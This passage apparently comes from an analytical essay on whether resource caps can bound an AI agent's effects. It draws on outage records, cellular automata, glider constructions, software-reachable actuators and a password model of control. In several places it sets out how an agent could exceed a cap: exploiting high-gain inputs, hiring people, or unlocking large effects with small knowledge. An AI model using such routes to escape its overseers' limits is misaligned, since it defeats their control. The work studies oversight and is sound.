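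METR also finds that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. A gain measured this way soon goes out of date, even if the instruction stays the same length. Installing a better model can increase the gain without any change to the computer's permissions or its connections to other machinery.

### Two readings of the record

People who think the danger is manageable can point out that each of these incidents reached a limit. Slammer ran out of vulnerable computers, the endless replies from middleboxes never exceeded the capacity of a connection, and CrowdStrike's file affected less than 1% of Windows machines. Several of the largest effects were accidents, and most services recovered within days. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) attributes the year's major outages mainly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems rather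 than cyberattacks.

Critics can reply that the limit was often just the number of machines within reach. Slammer would have infected more computers if more had been vulnerable, and CrowdStrike's file would have crashed more if more had been running the company's software. Of the barriers that engineers had designed in advance, patches and the separation between AWS's regions helped, but AWS's automatic repair and Microsoft's barriers between units failed. Critics can add that accidents are a poor guide to what an agent could do on purpose, because nobody selected them for their effects.

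The critics are right that testing on typical inputs does not give a dependable bound. CrowdStrike's earlier files and Microsoft's three months of normal operation showed no sign of the failures that followed. But these cases don't show that an outsider with a small budget could cause such effects at will. CrowdStrike had authorised access to every computer it crashed, and the outages at AWS and Microsoft depended on conditions inside the companies' own systems. Slammer and the middleboxes are better evidence for the critics, because in both cases a short message from an outsider was enough.

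Famous incidents are also a biased sample. If a staged release stops a faulty file after it has crashed 50 computers, few people outside the company will hear about it. To find out how often designed barriers work, researchers would need records of both the faults they stopped early and the faults that got through. A high share of early stops would support the view that engineers can control amplification. The evidence would be stronger if barriers also stopped a high share of deliberate attacks early.

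The distribution of incident sizes would help too. The Uptime Institute surveys data-centre operators about the cost of their most recent major outage. In its 2024 analysis, 54% put the cost above $100,000 and 20% above $1 million, according to CBINEWS's *云服务中断成因正在发生变化，从电力故障转向配置和运营管理* (2026). In the 2026 survey, the share above $100,000 was 57%, according to Haranas.

In 2024, the share of major outages costing more than a given amount falls by a factor of 2.7 between $100,000 and $1 million. If it fell by the same factor for every further tenfold increase in cost, about 7% of major outages would cost more than $10 million and nearly 3% more than $100 million. Each tenfold range of costs would then account for about 3.7 times as much total damage as the range below it, so a few extreme outages would cause most of the damage. If the share fell by a factor of more than ten for each tenfold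 increase, ordinary outages would cause most of it.

Two data points aren't enough to tell which pattern is right. The survey also mixes software faults with other causes, and CBINEWS notes that power problems are still the leading cause of major outages. A useful dataset would separate incidents by cause and include enough of the largest ones to show how quickly incidents become rarer as their size increases.

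A more direct test would measure how the largest gain people find grows with the effort they spend searching. An overseer could hire testers to look for high-gain inputs to a copy of the system, and record the largest gain found after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 hours. If that figure kept growing, a longer search could exceed any bound based on the tests. If it levelled off, the overseer could use the largest gain found, plus a margin, as a working bound.

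Levelling off could be misleading if the testers only tried inputs at random. In the example with one rare input in a million, 1,000 random attempts would almost certainly find only gains of 1, and so would the next 1,000. The testers would need at least the same tools and access to the software's code as the agent the cap is supposed to limit.

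## How far a few bits can steer the physical world

An agent that finds an input with a very large effect on a computer may still change little outside it. A program can run for years and produce only heat unless something turns its output into the kind of change the overseer is measuring. The coupling premise is that something does, and one dispute is over whether unlimited computation brings unlimited action. Another is over how to assign credit when a short message triggers a large effect, since most of that effect may be due to whoever built the machinery it sets off.

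### Computing without acting

Janzing (2010), in *Is there a physically universal cellular automaton or Hamiltonian?*, described a world in which machinery could do anything at all to any object. Take a cellular automaton and any finite region R of its cells. The automaton is *physically universal* if, for every transformation π of the region's contents, there is some arrangement e of the cells outside R and some time t such that

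α_t(e, c)|_R = π(c) for every initial content c of R

Here α_t is the effect of running the automaton's rule for t ticks, and |_R means we look only at the region afterwards. For example, π might turn every 0 in the region into a 1 and every 1 into a 0. The same arrangement has to work whatever the region contains, so the machinery outside must respond to contents that nobody knew in advance.

Janzing had laboratory physics in mind. When a computer-controlled laser changes the state of a few ions, physicists usually treat the laser and the computer as given. In a cellular automaton, the laser and the computer are just patterns in the cells around the ions, so building a machine and programming it are the same kind of act.

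Conway's Game of Life is a cellular automaton in which enthusiasts have built universal computers, but it is not physically universal. Each cell is on or off. A cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off turns on if exactly three are. Otherwise the cell is off at the next tick. Suppose a single cell is on, deep inside an otherwise empty region. As Aaronson explains in *A Physically Universal Cellular Automaton*, it turns off at the next tick and leaves no trace. By the time a signal from outside arrives, the region is the same as if it had always been empty, so no machinery can treat the two cases differently.

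A physically universal automaton therefore has to be reversible, meaning that different configurations never lead to the same one. But reversibility isn't enough. *A Physically Universal Cellular Automaton* (Schaeffer, 2014) gives the example of a reversible automaton, designed by Norman Margolus, that computes with colliding balls but also allows walls that nothing can move or cross. No machinery outside a closed box made of these walls can determine what is inside or remove the box.

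Schaeffer then constructed an automaton that is physically universal. Each cell is empty or holds a particle, and each particle moves diagonally by one cell per tick. Particles pass through one another unless exactly three meet in a two-by-two block, in which case two of them are meeting head-on and the third bounces back the way it came. To transform the contents of a square, the surrounding particles do the following:

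1. They wait for the square to empty. Schaeffer proved that any particles in a square 2n cells wide leave it within 2n ticks, in four groups that move off along the diagonals. The groups still carry all the information about the original contents.
2. They intercept the four groups and line the information up in a column.
3. They collide with the column in a pattern that works like logic gates. These collisions work out what the square contained, apply the transformation, and calculate which particles must return to produce the result.
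4. They send four new groups back, which meet in the square and form the desired contents.

Schaeffer estimates that this takes about 50,000 ticks for a 10-by-10 square and a simple transformation. Salo and Törmä later found a physically universal automaton on a line, in *A One-Dimensional Physically Universal Cellular Automaton* (2015).

The tendency of particles to disperse makes Schaeffer's construction possible but prevents endless computation. Any finite collection of particles soon separates into four groups that never meet again, so a longer calculation needs more particles at the start. A large enough pattern in Schaeffer's automaton can still carry out any transformation of a region, so this ability doesn't imply the ability to compute forever. The converse also fails, because in Life a finite pattern can compute forever but can't carry out every such transformation.

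Unlimited action may also require a lot of resources. Schaeffer's particles never multiply, so an overseer who counts them will never see an increase. The arrangement outside may have to be far larger than the region it controls. A 10-by-10 square has 2^100 possible contents, and a transformation that sets only one cell can assign a 0 or a 1 to each of them independently. Specifying an arbitrary transformation of this kind therefore takes 2^100 bits, or about 10^30.

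Aaronson compares a computer that can't affect its surroundings to an academic in an ivory tower, who can look for exceptions to Goldbach's conjecture but can't build a shelter. To act, a computer also needs sensors that detect the state of its surroundings and actuators that change it. The Goldbach program from Pérez-Acle's paper is harmless until someone connects it to a safe. This supports the view that computation alone has no physical effects, but it doesn't help an overseer whose computers already have actuators. An agent can also do great harm without anything close to physical universality. Aaronson points out that no ordinary computer is physically universal, and he doesn't know whether our universe is.

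### Universal control makes isolation harder

Janzing proved that in a physically universal cellular automaton, no finite set of guard cells can put a region into a chosen state and keep it there forever. Suppose some guards could do this from tick t₀ onwards. Consider a second area with the same shape as the region and its guards, more than t₀ cells away. By physical universality, some arrangement of the remaining cells makes the two areas swap contents. Influence travels at most one cell per tick, so the swap finishes after tick t₀. The region then holds whatever was in the corresponding part of the distant area, which need not be the chosen state.

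Janzing also found a trade-off between easy control and good isolation. Suppose setting k two-state cells correctly is enough to swap a region's contents with those of its surroundings. Random surroundings will contain that setting with probability 2^−k, so the swap will sometimes happen by accident. A region of 1,000 cells then ends up with at least 1,000/2^k bits of entropy, a measure of disorder. This is about 1 bit if k is 10, but only about a trillionth of a bit if k is 50. A larger k makes accidental swaps rarer, but someone who knows the correct setting can still cause one.

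An automaton with permanent walls avoids these results because it isn't physically universal, and a one-way network link relies on a similar limit.

### Steering with coarse controls

People can't set the state of individual atoms by hand. Janzing (2018), in *Simple negative result for physically universal controllers with macroscopic interface*, asked whether it could be enough to control the large-scale features of a region's surroundings. The surroundings are divided into large blocks, and a description specifies only the share of cells in each state within each block, give or take a small tolerance. The question is whether such a description can guarantee that the surroundings will flip one particular cell and leave its right-hand neighbour alone.

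A description that specifies only shares can't guarantee that a chosen cell flips while the neighbour to its right stays unchanged. Any arrangement that comfortably fits the description should flip the chosen cell. If the whole arrangement is moved one cell to the right, the shares hardly change in a block with a vast number of cells, so the shifted arrangement still fits and should leave the neighbour unchanged. But the automaton's rule is the same everywhere, so the effect also moves one cell to the right and the neighbour flips.

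This rules out coarse control at an exact location, but not every kind of precise control. Janzing notes that people manipulate single atoms by moving equipment large enough to hold. A more realistic definition would probably measure a target's position relative to the equipment, though Janzing found no obvious way to do this.

The sender of a short message to a computer doesn't have to be precise, because engineers have already built the precision into the digital hardware. A finger can land anywhere on a key and the computer will register the same letter, which it can then pass to a machine that cuts metal to within a hundredth of a millimetre.

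### Consequences that fade and consequences that grow

Some AI safety researchers distinguish objects by how long their consequences remain steerable. Moving a small rock on a table changes the future in countless ways, but the steerable consequences shrink over time. Nobody can predict the changes decades ahead, so the rock is useless for steering anything that far in the future. Suppose instead that someone engineers a rock-sized sample of mould to survive on Mars and sends it there. The steerable consequences would grow over time, because the mould might cover the planet in a few decades, and a small change to its genes beforehand could restrict it to low ground or to the northern hemisphere.

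By this standard, every machine that existed in 2021 was more like the rock. Without people, power grids would have failed, and the machines that depended on them would have stopped. Even satellites with their own power supply could not have repaired or replaced themselves. The Mars rovers had large effects on Earth, but only because people used the data they sent back.

The same researchers have posed a question about how far consequences can spread in the Game of Life, using a grid 10^30 cells on each side. Someone chooses the starting state of a square in one corner, 10^20 cells on each side, and every other cell starts at random. Can they choose it so that the whole grid looks like a smiley face after 10^60 ticks? The square contains only one in every 10^20 of the grid's cells, and they must design it without seeing the rest.

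The target has to be simple, and a close resemblance has to count, because the corner has only 2^(10^40) possible starting states, too few to produce each of the grid's 2^(10^60) possible patterns exactly. The design also can't succeed every time. If the opposite corner happened to contain the same design turned upside down, and all the other cells were off, the grid would look the same upside down at every later tick, so it couldn't form a smiley face. A more reasonable requirement is success from 99% of random starts.

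One proposed answer is to build an AI in the corner that senses its surroundings, makes plans and expands. A stronger hypothesis is that any pattern with so much influence must work this way. Critics reply that something much simpler might do, such as a moving wall that sweeps away debris, followed by copies of a machine that each track their position and draw their part of the face. Trees and bacteria have reshaped much of the Earth without making plans. By late 2021, Game of Life enthusiasts had made progress on clearing random debris but had not proved that any method would work. If the critics are right, an overseer can't rule out that a system's effects will keep spreading by checking that the system isn't intelligent.

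### Building anything with fifteen gliders

Enthusiasts know much more about what a small pattern can do when the rest of the grid is empty. A glider is a five-cell pattern that moves one cell diagonally every four ticks, and colliding gliders can produce larger patterns. LifeWiki's *Reverse caber-tosser* describes a design in which 15 gliders can build any pattern that can be built from gliders. LifeWiki's *Glider synthesis* also gives 15 as the lowest number known to be enough. The first such design, in June 2018, needed 329 gliders. Enthusiasts reduced this to 17 in September 2020 and to 15 in November 2022, and think that 13 or even 12 may be possible.

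Since all gliders are alike, the instructions have to be in the distances between them. Berger (2022), in *Building arbitrary Life patterns in 15 gliders*, explains how a design of this kind reads them. Some of the gliders build a fixed station. Others build a distant object that travels towards the station at one cell every 12 ticks. The station then does the following:

1. It sends a glider to meet the object. If the object starts D cells away, the two close the gap at a third of a cell per tick and meet after 3D ticks. By then the object has advanced D/4 cells.
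2. A glider comes back. It has to cover 3D/4 cells, which takes another 3D ticks, and the object advances another D/4. The object is now D/2 cells away.
3. If D was odd, the station rounds the new distance down and reads a 1. If D was even, it reads a 0.
4. It repeats this until the object arrives.

A starting distance of 13 becomes 6, then 3, then 1, then 0, so the station reads 1, 0, 1, 1, the binary digits of 13 from right to left. Each digit is a command to a mechanism that builds patterns by firing gliders at a target. A longer starting distance can hold more commands, and the last commands clear away the machinery. The 15-glider version replaces the station and the approaching object with four moving sources of gliders, but its signals carry information in the same way.

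A version from August 2024 builds a *spacefiller*, a pattern that grows in every direction without end. Its starting distance encodes 862,565 bits, of which 282,978 describe the spacefiller and the rest are for the mechanism, so the distance has roughly 260,000 digits. No simulator can run the full pattern, so enthusiasts test a smaller one that feeds in the same bits more quickly. Even a recipe of about 2,000 bits takes 5.23 × 10^615 ticks.

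An overseer who limits the number of gliders to 15 therefore doesn't limit what they can build. Like a limit on message length, a further limit on the distances between them would cap the number of different designs but not the size of the result, since a spacefiller grows forever.

Goucher's *29-year-old Conway conjecture settled* discusses stable patterns that no collision of gliders can produce, because part of the pattern must have been there in every earlier generation. The 15-glider design relies on an empty grid, and a few stray cells in the wrong place could wreck it.

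### Actuators that software can already reach

Outside the Game of Life, people have connected software to a growing range of machinery since 2021. Software placed trades and paid bills long before then, but AI models now make broader decisions about money. In 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose what to stock, set prices, dealt with customers, and asked workers at Andon Labs, a partner company, to restock the shelves. The shop lost money, partly because customers talked Claude into giving discounts.

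A few bits can also steer laboratories, vehicles and people. In early 2026 OpenAI described a trial in which GPT-5 designed several rounds of protein-production experiments and robots at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks carried them out. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several cities. Delivery and ride-hailing apps direct large numbers of workers to their next destination.

The judgement from 2021 still stands. People restocked Claude's shop and handled the laboratory's chemicals, and people still clean and repair the taxis. No machine can yet both maintain its own power supply and manufacture its own replacements, so the effects a machine can steer would still fade if people stopped helping.

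An overseer, though, needs to know which actuators a message can reach while the world is working normally, so "without human help" is the wrong test. People keep the power on and repair the machines for their own reasons, and an agent can benefit from this without persuading anyone. The Slammer worm needed only a network that people were already running. An agent with money can also hire people to do what its machines can't, as Claude's shop did on a small scale. The actuators a message can reach have become more numerous and more varied.

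The evidence for very large steerable effects is weaker. A shop, a laboratory trial and a taxi each have limited capacity, and their operators can turn them off. These cases show that coupling is common, but not how large an effect one message could have through all such systems together.

### How much control a password gives

A measure of control makes the dispute over credit easier to assess. An agent has b bits of control over an outcome if it can reliably choose among 2^b possibilities. John Wentworth asked how many bits of control an agent can gain from one bit of observation. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* connects this question to earlier work in information theory.

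In a simple case, one bit of observation adds one bit of control. Suppose a lamp is on when a switch and a hidden coin show different values, and off when they match. If the agent can't see the coin, the lamp is equally likely to be on or off whatever the agent does, so the agent has zero bits of control. Once the agent sees the coin, it can choose whether the lamp is on, which gives it one bit of control. This example doesn't establish that N bits of observation can never add more than N bits of control.

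A lock is a counterexample. Suppose a channel can carry a million-bit message, but passes the message on only if it arrives with the correct 50-bit password. Otherwise the channel outputs nothing but zeros. An agent that has to guess the password succeeds with probability 2^−50, so its expected control is

2^−50 × 1,000,000 ≈ 10^−9 bits

An agent that knows the password has a million bits of control. Fifty bits of knowledge multiply its control by 2^50, or about 10^15, and in this example someone could attach an even larger channel to the same password.

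This is consistent with the *Touchette–Lloyd theorem*, which limits how far a controller can reduce a system's entropy but not the controller's ability to choose the outcome. Under the theorem, each bit of information the controller gathers about the system can reduce its entropy by at most one bit more than the best the controller could do without that information. An agent without the password can already make the output almost perfectly predictable, because it will nearly always be a string of zeros. The password lets the agent decide what the output will be.

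Even with the lock, a resource cap that limits message length also limits the agent's control. To use all its control, the agent has to send the million-bit message as well as the password, a total of 1,000,050 bits, so it gets slightly less than one bit of control for each bit it sends. Conversely, a person can have only one bit of control and still open 1,000 doors, if a single button opens them all.

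### Counting the mechanism

A lock is an artificial device, so knowledge might not have such large effects in a world with laws like ours. The basic laws of physics are reversible and never erase information, but the lock appears to erase any message that arrives with the wrong password.

Reversible laws do allow locks. Imagine a world that consists of a long string of bits, which its laws change by means of *Fredkin gates*. A Fredkin gate looks at one bit, and swaps two others if that bit is 1. Running the gate twice restores the original bits, so it never destroys information. To build a small lock, take two spare bits, f₁ = 0 and f₂ = 1, and apply three gates:

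1. If the agent's bit is 1, swap f₁ and f₂.
2. If the password bit is 1, swap f₁ and f₂.
3. If f₂ is now 1, swap the message bit with the target bit.

The first two gates leave f₂ at 1 exactly when the agent's bit matches the password. The message then moves to the target. The spare bits act as a kind of fuel, because they no longer have known values and must be replaced before anyone can use the lock again. With more gates, the same method works for longer passwords and messages, so a reversible world puts no general limit on how much control one bit can unlock, provided it already contains the gates, the fuel and the connections.

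A defender of the one-for-one rule can object that the agent must also know about the mechanism. Suppose a 40-bit password gives access to a rich player's account in an online game. Someone who knew the password but had never heard of the game could do very little with it. On this view, the agent's knowledge of the game must be counted too, so 40 bits is far too low.

This objection is partly right. In a world of 2^30 bits, about a billion, specifying the location of one bit takes 30 bits. A gate that compares two bits and swaps two others has four locations to specify, which takes 120 bits. If the agent had to learn a separate gate for every bit of a million-bit message, it would need 120 million bits of knowledge to get a million bits of control.

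But mechanisms are usually regular, so their descriptions can be much shorter. If the message and the target each occupy a continuous stretch, the agent can learn one gate and that it repeats a million times along the string. That takes the same 120 bits, plus about 20 for the number of repetitions. Even if a full description of the 50-bit lock took 1,000 bits, the agent would control a million bits by knowing 1,050, or about 950 bits of control per bit of knowledge. Real machinery is often regular in the same way, since one manual covers every copy of a machine.

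Incomplete knowledge reduces an agent's control over time. Suppose a world has N bits and the agent doesn't know a fraction u of the gates. Each unknown gate may scramble a bit the agent was relying on, so after t gates only about e^(−ut/N) of those bits are still reliable. If N is one million and a tenth of the gates are unknown, 37% remain reliable after 10 million gates. This is why the rock on the table is useless for long-term steering. Engineered systems last longer because their designers repair errors and keep outside influences away.

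### Who gets the credit

Another way to do the accounting credits the builders. Somebody had to make the million-bit channel, and the agent with the password only chose how to use it. Similarly, the person who opens a dam did not collect the water. The same reasoning applies to installed software and to an amplifier's power supply.

The water floods the valley however we divide the credit between the agent and the builder. A resource cap limits only what the agent uses, which doesn't include the resources that went into building the dam and the channel. If two agents have the same budget and face the same lock, but only one knows the password, their control differs by about a million bits. The builder's contribution is the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference.

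If an overseer counted the whole mechanism as part of the agent's resources to preserve the inequality, the gain would be much smaller, perhaps even less than one. The agent could still produce the full effect within its original budget, because only the accounting would have changed. To enforce the new total, the overseer would need authority over the dam and the channel as well as the agent.

The accounting helps identify what to control. A longer password keeps out agents that guess, but doesn't stop an agent that knows it. Requiring a second password from somebody else would stop that agent from acting alone, as long as it can't obtain the other password or persuade its holder to help. Narrowing the channel to 1,000 bits a day would limit the agent to 1,000 bits of control a day, regardless of who is credited with that control.
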